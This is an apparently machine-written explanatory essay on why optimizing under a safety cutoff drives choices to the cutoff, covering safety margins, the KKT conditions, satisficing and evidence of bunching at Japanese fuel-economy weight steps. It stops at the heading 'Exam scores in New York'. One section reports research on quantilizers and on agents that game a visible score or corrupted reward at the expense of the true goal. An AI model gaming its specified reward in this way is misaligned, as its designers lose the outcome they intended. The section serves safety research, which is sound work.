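# Why optimization under a safety cutoff ends at the cutoff, and how safety margins keep a gap

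## Cutoffs, true limits and the gap between them

A safety cutoff is a limit that an option must meet before anyone may choose it. Building codes set a minimum strength for beams, nuclear regulators set a maximum temperature for reactor fuel, and a parent shopping for a car may refuse anything with fewer than four stars in a crash test. After rejecting every option that fails, the chooser usually takes the best of those left, such as the lightest beam, the reactor setting with the highest output, or the cheapest car.

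When making an option safer reduces its performance, people who follow this rule tend to choose an option that barely passes, and a small error can then make it fail. Engineers respond by keeping some distance, usually called a safety margin, between the options they accept and the point of failure. Both the problem and the remedy are easier to understand if we separate three values that people often confuse: the value at which harm begins, the value a rule requires, and the value an option achieves.

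### Screening and weighing

The rule has different names in different fields. Marketing researchers call it consider-then-choose. *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model* describes a "noncompensatory" first stage, in which a strength on one attribute cannot make up for a failure on another, and a "compensatory" second stage, in which the shopper trades off the attributes of the surviving products. Mathematicians use the epsilon-constraint method for problems with several goals. *The eps-Constraint Method*, an entry in GAMS's library of optimization software, explains that the analyst optimizes one goal and turns the others into constraints, then varies the required levels to generate a range of efficient trade-offs.

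The obvious alternative is to weigh safety against performance all the way through. The chooser gives each option a total, say performance plus *w* times safety, where *w* expresses how much performance one unit of safety is worth, and takes the option with the highest total. Suppose a buyer compares three vans, each with a score out of 100 for crash protection and another for payload:

| Van | Crash protection | Payload |
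|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 48 |
| C | 60 | 70 |

With a cutoff of 70 for crash protection, van C drops out and van A beats van B by 50 to 48 on payload, even though van B has 18 more points of protection. A buyer who instead weighs the scores with *w* = 1 gets totals of 122, 138 and 130 for vans A, B and C, and picks van B. With *w* = 0.5, the totals are 86, 93 and 100, and van C wins. Van A doesn't win under any weight, because it beats van B only if *w* is below 1/9 and beats van C only if *w* is above 5/3. The cutoff rule can therefore lead to a choice that no fixed weight would support.

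The difference comes from how each method values one more unit of safety. Under weighing, a unit is worth *w* everywhere. Under the cutoff, the unit that lifts an option from just below the line to the line decides whether the option is available at all, and every unit after that earns nothing. This doesn't require the buyer to believe that extra protection is worthless. The procedure simply gives no credit for it. (Real choosers can of course mix the two methods, and let safety count again in the second stage. The rule in its pure form compares the survivors on performance alone.)

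There are decent reasons to accept this. Weighing requires someone to state how much safety they would trade for performance, which is hard to do and harder to defend in public when the safety is other people's. Weighing also lets high enough performance make up for a poor safety score, as van C's payload did when *w* was 0.5. A cutoff prevents this, and an inspector can check whether an option passes without knowing the buyer's preferences.

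### Objective, constraint and feasible set

Engineers state the same rule in terms of optimization. Martins and Ning's textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* defines optimization as finding the best possible solution by changing variables that the designer controls, often subject to constraints. The *objective* is the quantity the designer wants to make as small or as large as possible, such as weight or output. A *constraint* is a condition that a design must satisfy to be acceptable, and the *feasible set* is all the designs that satisfy every constraint. A safety cutoff is a constraint in such a problem, and "take the best of what remains" means finding the best value of the objective within the feasible set.

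*Optimization Definition and Formulation*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a designer who wants the lightest bridge whose maximum stress stays below the yield strength, the stress at which the metal begins to deform permanently. (Stress is force divided by the area that carries it.) Once the stress is below that value, the chapter says, "the stress level is not important." The stress level would still matter to anyone driving over a real bridge, but in the mathematical problem, a bridge at 40 percent of its yield strength and one at 99 percent are equally acceptable, and only weight determines which is better.

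Anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the objective and the constraints has no influence on the result. Martins and Ning warn that an optimizer, the program that searches for the best design, tends to exploit any weakness in how the engineer has set up the problem. In their example, an optimizer that minimizes a structure's weight with no lower bound on thickness arrives at negative thicknesses, because these yield negative weight. An engineer would notice a negative thickness at once, but a design with no distance left from a safety cutoff looks normal and meets the stated constraints.

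### The true limit, the cutoff and the option

The *true limit* is the value at which harm or failure begins. The *acceptance cutoff* is the value an option must reach to be accepted, whether set by a law, a standard or the chooser. People easily confuse the two because a well-known cutoff soon feels like a fact of nature.

Nuclear reactor safety criteria include a cutoff set below the true limit. The fuel in a common type of reactor sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, which heat up if the reactor loses its coolant. Criteria from the 1970s cap the peak cladding temperature at 1204 °C (2200 °F). According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), this cutoff is below the temperature at which oxidation of the zirconium in the cladding becomes self-sustaining. That temperature is in turn below the point at which specialists expect significant radioactive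 releases from the fuel. The true limit is therefore somewhere above 1204 °C, and exactly where depends partly on whether one counts the runaway reaction or the release as the harm.

An organisation that has to meet an official cutoff may hold itself to a *stricter internal threshold*. Testing laboratories call the interval between the two a guard band. Each option also has an *achieved value*, which is the temperature, stress or error rate it reaches. The line below shows these two values for the cladding, along with the official cutoff and the true limit. The figures of 1100 and 1150 °C are invented for illustration.

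```
 safer                                            more dangerous
 ──┬───────────────┬───────────────┬─────────────────┬───────►
 1100 °C        1150 °C         1204 °C        higher, known
 achieved       internal       acceptance      only roughly
  value         threshold        cutoff         true limit

   |◄─────────── slack ───────────►|◄── gap between ──►|
                                      cutoff and limit
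```

A gap can lie in either of two places. One is between the cutoff and the true limit, and it exists because whoever set the cutoff set it cautiously. The other is between the option and the cutoff. This is the option's *slack*: how far it lies on the safe side of the cutoff, which is zero when it only just passes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes the nuclear industry's approach as having both parts, namely to define a safety limit and then to stay under it. (By "safety limit" it means the 1204 °C, the acceptance cutoff in the terms used here.)

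The gap between cutoff and limit exists mostly because nobody knows the limit well. To find out how the strength of a fuel tube or a containment building varies, engineers would have to test a large number of them to destruction, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considers prohibitively expensive. The regulator therefore sets the cutoff below the point where damage begins, and leaves a wider gap when there is less data or more at stake. The gap also has to cover events and phenomena that no one has thought of.

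This gap does not have to exist. In *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes a similar distinction for reactors and notes that the distance between the safety limit and the regulator's criterion could be zero, depending on what the regulator stipulates. A regulator who has misjudged where damage starts could even set the cutoff beyond the true limit, so that an option could pass with slack to spare and still cause harm. If the cutoff is cautious, however, an option with no slack may still be a long way from harm. For example, the IAEA notes that when a calculated cladding temperature reaches the criterion, which it rounds to 1200 °C, the fuel has not necessarily reached its safety limit, which in this case is the loss of a shape that coolant can still cool.

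The achieved value is uncertain too. No one lets a reactor lose its coolant to measure how hot the cladding gets, so analysts calculate the temperature with a computer model. For a long time they used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the calculated value was closer to the cutoff than the real one probably would be. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, critics objected early on that the models were too crude to show how far a plant was from the limit, and that nobody could prove that combining pessimistic assumptions produces a pessimistic prediction.

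Cutoffs outside engineering have a similar problem. *A Theory of Cutoff Formation Under Imperfect Information* treats a "level cutoff" as the minimum acceptable value of an imperfect screening indicator. For example, the parent with the four-star rule wants a car that protects children in real crashes, but screens cars on a test score that tracks this protection only roughly.

One option can also have a position on many such lines. Besides the temperature criterion, the cladding has a second one that limits oxidation to 17 percent of its thickness. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out that a complex plant has a separate margin for every barrier and every way that barrier can fail. A design may have plenty of slack on one line and none on another.

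### Meanings of "safety margin"

Engineers use "safety margin" for several of these distances, sometimes without noticing that they disagree. The IAEA first defines it as the difference or ratio between the value at which a component fails and the actual value in the plant, which covers the whole distance from the option to the true limit. Because both values are often uncertain, the IAEA then gives a practical definition, the difference between the regulator's criterion and the calculated value, which covers only the distance from the option to the cutoff. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says that in the nuclear industry the phrase implicitly refers to the distance beyond the cutoff, from the safety limit to the onset of damage, and that specialists in the same discussion may mean different things by it. Viktorov's *Safety margins in deterministic safety analysis* treats the overall margin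 as made up of several components.

Civil engineers have yet another meaning, which depends on two ideas from statistics. The *standard deviation* measures how widely a set of values spreads around its average (it is the square root of the average squared distance from it). The *normal distribution* is the symmetric, bell-shaped pattern in which about 68 percent of values lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two. Civil engineers recognised decades ago that neither the load on a structure nor its strength is a single number. Both vary, so the engineers compared the averages and divided by the combined spread:

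margin = (average strength − average load) / √(σ²<sub>strength</sub> + σ²<sub>load</sub>)

Here each σ is a standard deviation, and the margin has no units. If average strength exceeds average load by 20 units, the margin is 4 when the combined spread is 5 and 1 when it is 20. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the margin alone determines the probability that the load exceeds the strength. This margin is more commonly called the reliability index, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls it the "margin to damage" to distinguish it from the nuclear usage.

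Aerospace engineers also use the term "margin of safety" for the fraction by which a structure's strength exceeds the expected load multiplied by a required factor of safety. A structure with a margin of zero therefore still meets the requirement.

From here on, a *safety margin* is a distance that someone deliberately keeps between the point where they stop accepting options and the limit that must not be crossed. The gap between a cautious cutoff and the true limit is a safety margin. So is the gap between a stricter internal threshold and an official cutoff, because the organisation must not cross the official cutoff. Slack that an option happens to have is not a safety margin, because the rule allows the chooser to give it up for better performance.

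### The steel rod

For example, a designer wants the lightest steel rod that can carry a weight hanging from its lower end. The expected load is 100 kilonewtons (kN), or 100,000 newtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The steel has a strength of 250 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). Above that stress it starts to stretch permanently, which counts as failure here.

The length and the material are already fixed, so the designer controls one variable, the cross-sectional area *A* in square millimetres. For simplicity the load does not include the rod's own weight. A metre of steel rod weighs about 7.85 grams for every square millimetre of area, so the lightest rod is the thinnest. The stress in the rod is the load divided by the area. In the terms introduced above, the problem is:

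- **Objective:** make the mass per metre, 0.00785 × *A* kilograms, as small as possible.
- **Constraint:** keep the stress within the strength, 100,000 / *A* ≤ 250.
- **Feasible set:** every area *A* of 400 mm² or more.

A designer compares three rods. A rod of 300 mm² weighs about 2.4 kg per metre, but the designer rejects it because its stress would be 333 N/mm², above the cutoff of 250. A rod of 500 mm² weighs 3.9 kg per metre and has a stress of 200 N/mm², which leaves slack of 50. A rod of 1,000 mm² has a stress of only 100 N/mm² and slack of 150, but it weighs twice as much. A designer who follows the rule takes the lighter of the two rods that pass, and the thicker rod's additional 100 N/mm² of slack doesn't affect the choice.

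The acceptance cutoff here is 250 N/mm². The true limit is the stress at which the particular bar delivered starts to stretch, which may be somewhat above or below 250 N/mm². The achieved value is also uncertain, because 100 kN is only the expected load. A more cautious designer could set a stricter internal threshold or multiply the expected load by a factor of safety before checking the stress, but this one has done neither. The cutoff equals the best estimate of the strength, so the problem as stated contains no safety margin, and any distance between the rod and failure has to come from slack.

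## Why the best option that passes usually sits at the cutoff

The designer of the steel rod had only three rods to compare, but a workshop that can turn steel to any thickness could make a lighter one than the 500 mm² rod. Shaving that rod down to 490 mm² saves about 80 grams per metre and raises the stress from 200 to 204 N/mm², which still passes. The workshop can keep shaving until the area reaches 400 mm², where the stress is exactly at the cutoff of 250 N/mm² and any further shaving would push it over. The lightest rod that passes therefore weighs 3.14 kg per metre.

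### The exchange argument

The same reasoning applies to much more than rods. Suppose an option passes with slack. If some of that slack can be traded for better performance, the altered option still passes and performs better, so the original was not the best. When slack can always be traded for performance, the best option that passes has no slack.

The argument holds even when the chooser is careful and the cutoff is strict. A designer who halved the permitted stress to 125 N/mm² would get a rod of 800 mm², twice as heavy, with a stress of exactly 125 N/mm². Making the cutoff stricter changes the best option, but its slack is still zero.

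Engineers who optimize structures treat this as common knowledge. Kharmanda and Antypas (2018), in *Reliability-based design optimization using optimum safety factors for large-scale problems*, write that optimum designs are usually pushed to the constraint boundary, leaving little or no room for tolerances in design, manufacture and operation. Biswas and Sharma (2020), in *A Single-Loop Shifting Vector Method with Conjugate Gradient Search*, also write that the optimum is "generally" on the boundary, and warn that such a design can fail because materials, geometry or operating conditions vary. Both papers mention this as background to their own methods and don't measure how often it happens. They need the words "usually" and "generally" because it is not always possible to trade safety for better performance.

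### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

With several variables and several cutoffs, it is no longer obvious which slack can be exchanged for what. Mathematicians handle this with a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951, but William Karush had already proved the same result in his 1939 master's thesis, which is why his name was added (Cottle, 2012).

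Write the problem as making *f*(*x*) as small as possible, where *x* stands for all the variables the designer controls and *f* is the objective, such as mass. Write each cutoff as *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0, so that a negative value means slack, zero means that the option only just passes, and a positive value means that it fails. The conditions attach a number λᵢ, called a multiplier, to each cutoff. As Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list them, the conditions for a problem with only inequality constraints are:

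1. *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 for every cutoff, so the option passes.
2. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every cutoff.
3. λᵢ × *g*ᵢ(*x*) = 0 for every cutoff.
4. ∇*f*(*x*) + Σ λᵢ∇*g*ᵢ(*x*) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of rates at which a function changes as each variable changes. With a single variable, the gradient is the slope.

The fourth condition is the exchange argument written in calculus. If a small change to the design could reduce the mass without using up any safety on the cutoffs that the design meets exactly, the designer could make that change and get a better design. The best design therefore allows no such change. In *Nonlinear Programming*, Kuhn and Tucker then apply a theorem about inequalities that Farkas had proved around 1900. By this theorem, when no such change exists, a weighted sum of the slopes of those cutoffs must exactly balance the slope of the objective. The weights are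 the multipliers.

The third condition has its own name, *complementary slackness*. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so for each cutoff, either the slack is zero or the multiplier is. A cutoff with a positive multiplier is an active constraint, meaning that the best option meets it exactly. If the option has slack on a cutoff, the multiplier for that cutoff must be zero. (Both can be zero at once, when the option that would have been best without the cutoff happens to lie right on it.)

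For the rod, the objective is 0.00785 × *A*, which has a slope of 0.00785 kg per metre for each mm² of area. The cutoff is easiest to write in newtons, as the load minus what the rod can carry: 100,000 − 250 × *A* ≤ 0. Its slope is −250. The fourth condition becomes

0.00785 − 250λ = 0,

so λ is 0.0000314 kg per metre for each newton, or about 0.031 kg per metre for each kilonewton. Because this is greater than zero, complementary slackness requires 100,000 − 250 × *A* to be zero, and *A* is 400 mm².

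Kuhn and Tucker give an exception to these conditions, in which the feasible set narrows to an outward-pointing cusp. The best point is the tip of the cusp, but no multipliers satisfy the fourth condition there. Kuhn and Tucker exclude such shapes with an assumption called a constraint qualification. The best point in this example still has no slack, so the exception affects the calculation of prices but not the conclusion about where the optimum lies.

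### Multipliers as prices

The multiplier also measures how much performance is lost as the cutoff tightens. If the rod had to carry 101 kN instead of 100, it would need another 4 mm² of steel, which weighs 0.031 kg per metre, the value of λ for one kilonewton. Boyd and Vandenberghe show more generally that, under suitable conditions, the multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective changes as the limit moves. Economists call it the *shadow price* of the constraint, because it acts like a price even though nobody pays it.

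Kuhn and Tucker describe a producer who makes as much of one commodity as possible from limited stocks of others. The slack in each constraint is the unused amount of a stock, and the multiplier is that stock's price. If some of a stock is left over, its price is zero, because having a little more of it would not let the producer make more.

The size of a shadow price depends on the units of the cutoff, and it is only exact for small changes. If the designer lowers the permitted stress from 250 N/mm² instead of raising the load, the first 1 N/mm² adds about 0.0126 kg per metre. At that rate, going down to 200 N/mm² would add 0.63 kg, but the rod's cross-section grows from 400 to 500 mm², which actually adds 0.79 kg. Loosening the cutoff from 250 to 300 N/mm² saves 0.52 kg rather than 0.63. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove a general inequality behind this pattern. For a problem like the rod, where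 the shadow price is exact for small changes, an estimate based on it is never too high for the mass added by tightening and never too low for the mass saved by loosening.

Shadow prices give a hint about which cutoffs people are likely to challenge. A cutoff with a shadow price of zero is easy to keep because relaxing it gains no performance. A manager who needs more performance has the most reason to question a cutoff with a high shadow price.

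Among the three vans compared earlier, the one that won under the cutoff could not win under any fixed weight, which can happen when there are only a few options. The rod can have any area, and a fixed weight can lead to the same choice as the cutoff. A designer who minimized mass plus 0.01256 times the stress would also choose 400 mm². But the two methods give different answers when circumstances change. If the load doubles to 200 kN, a designer using the cutoff chooses 800 mm², which keeps the stress at 250 N/mm². A designer using the old weight chooses only 566 mm², where the stress is 354 N/mm² and the steel has begun to stretch permanently.

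### Why several cutoffs can bind at once

In a *linear program*, the objective and all the constraints are straight-line functions of the variables, so the feasible set has flat sides and corners. With two variables, it is a polygon.

Consider a chemical plant that makes *x* tonnes of one product and *y* tonnes of another each day, with invented figures. Its daily profit is 3*x* + 2*y*, in thousands of dollars. One safety rule limits the heat in the building, 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100, and another limits the fumes, *x* + *y* ≤ 70. Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. The profit at each corner of the feasible set is:

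| *x* | *y* | Heat (limit 100) | Fumes (limit 70) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 30 | 40 | 100 | 70 | 170 |

The best plan makes 30 tonnes of the first product and 40 of the second, and it has no slack on either safety rule.

Checking the corners is enough, because profit changes at a constant rate along any straight line. From a point inside the polygon, a manager can keep moving in a direction that raises profit until they reach an edge. They can then move along the edge in the better direction until another constraint stops them at a corner. If profit is the same all along an edge, every point on it is equally good, including the corners at its ends. A linear program that has a best value, and whose feasible set has corners, therefore reaches that value at a corner.

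Two constraints meet at a corner when there are two variables, and at least fifty meet when there are fifty. Some of these may only require that a quantity not be negative, but a large plan can easily sit exactly at many safety cutoffs at once, and an error on any one of them is enough to break a limit.

Each of the plant's two rules has a shadow price of 1, or 1,000 dollars a day. Lowering the heat limit to 99 changes the best plan to 29 and 41 tonnes and reduces the profit to 169. Lowering the fume limit to 69 instead also reduces the profit to 169. Suppose the plant can also store no more than 60 tonnes of the second product. The best plan is 20 tonnes below this limit, so the limit's shadow price is zero.

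Problems with curved constraints can behave the same way. Biswas and Sharma test several optimization methods on a standard problem with two variables, a linear objective and three curved constraints. The ordinary optimum has an objective value of 5.17, where lower is better. They then require each constraint to hold with a reliability index (the civil engineers' margin) of at least 3. With one established method, the optimum rises to 6.72, which is 30 percent worse. Simulation with a million samples gives reliability indices of 3.00 and 3.03 for two of the constraints, and an infinite one for the third. The optimum keeps a gap to failure because the new constraints require one, and for the first two constraints that gap is barely larger than required.

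### When the best option keeps some slack

A safety cutoff doesn't change the choice if the option that would be best without it already passes. In their proof, Kuhn and Tucker cover the case where the best point lies inside the feasible set. That point is best regardless of the constraints, and all the multipliers can be zero. Suppose the designer cares about price instead of mass, and the supplier sells 500 mm² rods in bulk but charges extra for anything thinner. The 500 mm² rod is then the cheapest, and it has slack of 50 N/mm² even though no margin was required.

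A different cutoff may also stop the exchange first. Steel stretches by about 1 mm per metre at a stress of 200 N/mm². If the rod may not stretch more than that, its area must be at least 500 mm², and the strength cutoff again has slack of 50. That slack is a by-product of the limit on stretching. If someone later relaxes the limit, perhaps because new fittings tolerate more movement, the lightest rod gets thinner and the slack disappears, even though the strength requirement is the same.

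Sometimes safety and performance improve together. An LED bulb uses less electricity than a filament bulb and also runs cooler. A buyer who rejects any bulb above a certain surface temperature, then picks the one that uses the least electricity, will probably end up far from the cutoff. The exchange argument doesn't apply here, because giving up safety doesn't improve performance. But people tend to adopt such improvements early, because nobody has a reason to object to them. The remaining choices more often involve a tradeoff between safety and performance.

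The remaining exception is that there may be too few options, since the exchange argument assumes that a slightly less safe and slightly better option exists. If a shop sells round rods only in diameter steps of 2 mm, the designer can't buy one with an area of exactly 400 mm². The 22 mm rod has an area of 380 mm² and fails. The 24 mm rod has an area of 452 mm² and a stress of 221 N/mm², so it passes with a slack of 29 N/mm².

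### How the number of options matters

This kind of slack disappears quickly. Suppose a designer collects candidate rods with areas drawn uniformly at random from 200 to 1,000 mm². On average, three quarters of them pass, and the designer takes the lightest of those.

If *k* rods pass, they divide the range from 400 to 1,000 mm² into *k* + 1 intervals of equal average width. The excess area of the lightest passing rod is the width of the first interval, so it averages 600 / (*k* + 1). With *n* candidates, averaging over the possible values of *k* gives an excess of almost exactly 800 / (*n* + 1), unless *n* is very small.

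| Candidates | Average excess over 400 mm² | Mass per metre at that area | Chance that the choice is within 20 mm² of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 193 mm² | 4.65 kg | 7% |
| 10 | 73 mm² | 3.71 kg | 22% |
| 100 | 8 mm² | 3.20 kg | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 mm² | 3.15 kg | over 99.9% |

(With three candidates, there is a 1 in 64 chance that none pass, and the average leaves out those cases.)

The rows differ only in how many candidates the designer compares. The rule and the designer's concern for safety stay the same. Comparing ten times as many candidates leaves roughly a tenth of the slack. A designer who compares ten rods by hand gets some protection because the search is coarse, while one who has a computer compare a thousand gets practically none. An organisation with a good safety record from comparing designs by hand might therefore be surprised when it switches to a computer, even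 though its cutoff hasn't changed.

The candidates don't have to be spread evenly for this to happen. If the sellers know the cutoff and make rods that only just meet it, there will be more candidates near 400 mm², and a shorter search will find one. If there are few candidates near the cutoff, finding one will take a longer search.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

Slack disappears because the chooser keeps looking for better performance, so one response is to stop looking. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people mostly do this, because they don't have the information or the computing power to find the best option. They set an *aspiration level*, the result they would regard as satisfactory, and when they examine options one at a time, they take the first that reaches it. This later became known as *satisficing*.

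In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon points out that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. In an appendix, he works out the ideal minimum price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Calculating it requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers, so a real seller would start high and adjust.

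Looking for a good option can take far less effort than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can go in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a clearly good position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play from each of the two starting positions he tried.

Under this rule, the designer picks up rods in random order and keeps the first that passes. All areas from 400 to 1,000 mm² are then equally likely, so the average area is 700 mm² and the average excess is 300 mm². The designer examines only 1.33 rods on average, and the number of rods in the pile no longer affects the excess. But the average rod chosen this way weighs 5.50 kg per metre, 75 percent more than the lightest rod that passes.

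This rule protects less than it seems to, because its result depends on the order in which options arrive. If the pile is sorted from thin to thick, the first rod that passes is also the lightest that passes. A designer who starts with a thin rod and thickens it until the calculation passes follows Simon's rule and still ends up at the cutoff.

Few designers would ignore weight. Simon allows a separate aspiration level for each thing the chooser cares about, and notes that a minimum level of performance works like another constraint. If the designer accepts only rods of up to 4.71 kg per metre, or 600 mm², the average excess falls to 100 mm². With a limit of 3.53 kg per metre, or 450 mm², it falls to 25 mm². Simon also expects aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, until only a few options remain satisfactory. If the designer keeps tightening the weight limit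 and never changes the safety cutoff, satisficing gradually becomes optimizing and the excess disappears.

### Choosing at random among acceptable options

Choosing at random from all the acceptable rods removes the problem of order, but the average excess is still 300 mm², so the added weight is the same. It saves no effort, because the designer must find all the acceptable rods before choosing.

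Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, developed a compromise between random choice and optimization. She was concerned with AI systems whose stated goal leaves out something people care about, such as a system that tries to make money on the stock market but whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a *quantilizer* as an agent that ranks actions by how well they serve the stated goal and then picks at random from the top few percent. That percentage is measured under a base distribution, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action.

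*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) calls the fraction *q*. With *q* = 1, the agent copies the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes an optimizer. If the base distribution is spread evenly over the acceptable rods and the goal is lightness, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks a random rod between 400 and 460 mm². Its average excess is 30 mm², or 300 × *q* mm² in general.

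Taylor's main result is a bound on how much harm this can do. A quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does, because it only discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, as long as harm can't be negative. The factor is 10 for *q* = 0.1 and 100 for *q* = 0.01. In the rod example, 5 of every 600 acceptable rods (0.8 percent) lie within 5 mm² of the cutoff. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks one of them 8.3 percent of the time, exactly ten times as often. An optimizer with enough rods to choose from would pick one almost every time.

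So quantilizing limits how often the choice lands near the cutoff, but it doesn't keep the choice away from it. A rod of 401 mm² is as likely as one of 459 mm². The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If sellers already aim for the cutoff, a random draw from what they sell will also land close to it. MIRI notes that quantilizers depend strongly on this distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. One reason to expect trouble with repetition is that the 1/*q* factors from each step multiply. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of three steps with *q* = 0.1 could follow a particular harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as often as the base distribution would.

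A related rule sets a threshold on the measured score instead of taking a fixed top fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that seeks situations with high reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, when some of the measured rewards are false. The agent picks at random among all situations whose measured reward reaches a threshold. If 1 percent of situations have a false reward, the paper recommends a threshold of 0.9, assuming that at least a tenth of all situations reach it. At most one in ten of those can have a false reward, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the same conditions, agents that pursued the highest measured reward could miss nearly all of the true reward. The random agent scores lower when the highest measured rewards are true, but it is much harder to mislead.

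Quantilizers have had mixed results in practice. Carey trained agents on altered versions of three simple games, in which the score the agent saw differed from the one the designer cared about. In all three, an agent that optimized the visible score did well on it and badly on the real one, and the quantilizers did better than this agent. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly outperformed plain imitation of human players in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is more favourable than these results.

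### Penalizing closeness to the cutoff

Stopping early and choosing at random both leave slack by accident, and both waste performance. A designer can instead give slack a value. The simplest way is to add a flat penalty to the mass for every mm² by which the rod's area falls short of, say, 500 mm². This penalty has an effect only if it exceeds the mass that each extra mm² of steel adds, which is 0.00785 kg per metre. A penalty of 0.005 kg per mm² therefore leaves the best rod at 400 mm², while a penalty of 0.01 kg per mm² moves it all the way to 500 mm².

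A penalty that grows steeply near the cutoff avoids this all-or-nothing behaviour. A common choice uses the natural logarithm. The designer minimizes

0.00785 × *A* − μ × ln(*A* − 400),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. As the area approaches 400 mm², the logarithm falls without limit and the penalty grows without limit, so a rod with no slack can never be the best. The minimum lies where one more mm² of steel adds as much mass as it removes in penalty, which happens when the excess area equals μ / 0.00785. With μ = 0.785, the excess is 100 mm², and the best rod has an area of 500 mm² and weighs 3.93 kg per metre. With μ ten times smaller, the excess is 10 mm².

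The logarithmic term gives the designer a predictable gap for much less weight than choosing at random, and more searching doesn't shrink the gap. With a thousand candidates, the chosen rod would be very close to 500 mm² instead of very close to 400. The difficulty is choosing μ. Some optimization programs add the same term only to help the computation and shrink μ towards zero as they run, which brings the answer back to the cutoff. A designer who wants to keep the gap has to hold μ fixed and needs some reason for its value.

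The gap also depends on how much performance matters to the designer. If the rod is for an aircraft and the designer counts every kilogram double, the same penalty leaves an excess of only 50 mm². Lowering the permitted stress to 200 N/mm² would give a rod of 500 mm² in both cases. The stress in the rod would then be at the new cutoff and 50 N/mm² below the old one.

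## How often real choices pile up at cutoffs

If people trade slack for performance until none is left, real products and test results should cluster just on the passing side of a cutoff, with few just on the failing side. Economists call this pattern *bunching* and have found it in car designs, exam scores and pollution readings. But factories with water-pollution permits mostly discharge far less than their limits allow.

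### How economists measure bunching

A cluster near a cutoff proves little by itself, because options might be common in that range anyway. An economist must therefore estimate how many there would have been without the cutoff. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, describes the standard method. The economist sorts observations into narrow bins, such as 10 kg of car weight, and counts each bin. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, excluding bins near the cutoff, and extend the curve across that range. The excess is the total number of observations above the curve on the passing side, and the deficit is the total shortfall below it on the failing side.

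Economists first used this method to study taxes. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes kinks, where the slope of people's choice set changes at a threshold, from notches, where its level jumps. A safety cutoff is a notch if it determines whether an option is available.

If people have only moved options across the cutoff, the excess on one side should about equal the deficit on the other. A larger deficit suggests that some options disappeared altogether. Marx found signs of this among American charities, which tend to keep their income just below the level above which they can't file a simplified tax form. Some of the charities missing from just above that level had probably filed late or not at all.

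The method's weak point is the curve, which has to be estimated because nobody observes the distribution without the cutoff. Marx shows that the curve can be wrong when a cutoff stays in place for years and each year's value depends on the previous year's, because earlier bunching distorts the data used to fit the curve.

Marx counts 73 papers in leading journals that estimate bunching, more than half of them at notches. These papers can't show how common bunching is overall, because researchers tend to look for it where they expect to find it.

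### Car weights in Japan

Japan sets fuel-economy targets for cars in steps, with easier targets for heavier cars. Under the schedule in force until 2008, a car just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, while a car of 1,520 kg had a target of only 10.5. A manufacturer could get an easier target by adding weight, but only if the added weight took the car over a step. (Manufacturers had to meet the targets on average across the cars they sold, so a single car could miss its own target.)

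Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, analysed all new cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. At the 1,520 kg step, they found 285 more versions than the roughly 104 their curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number. At the other steps for ordinary cars, the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 8.5. Almost all of the excess was in the 10 kg bin that began at each step, so manufacturers can evidently control weight very precisely.

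The best evidence that the steps caused the clusters comes from 2009, when the government introduced a new schedule with steps at different weights. The clusters moved to the new steps. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10 percent of versions heavier, by an average of 110 kg. They assume that no car moved up by more than one step, so the true increase may be larger.

The weight added in response to the fuel cutoffs also affects physical safety. A heavier car protects the people inside it better but is more dangerous to everyone else on the road. Ito and Sallee use an estimate that an extra 454 kg raises the chance that a car is involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.19 percent. An extra 110 kg would then add about 0.02 percentage points. If 10 percent of the 5 million cars sold each year are heavier by this amount, that means roughly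 110 additional deaths over the lifetimes of one year's cars. Ito and Sallee value this harm at about $1 billion a year. The estimate is rough, partly because the 10 percent is a share of the versions on sale, not of the cars sold.

### Exam scores in New York

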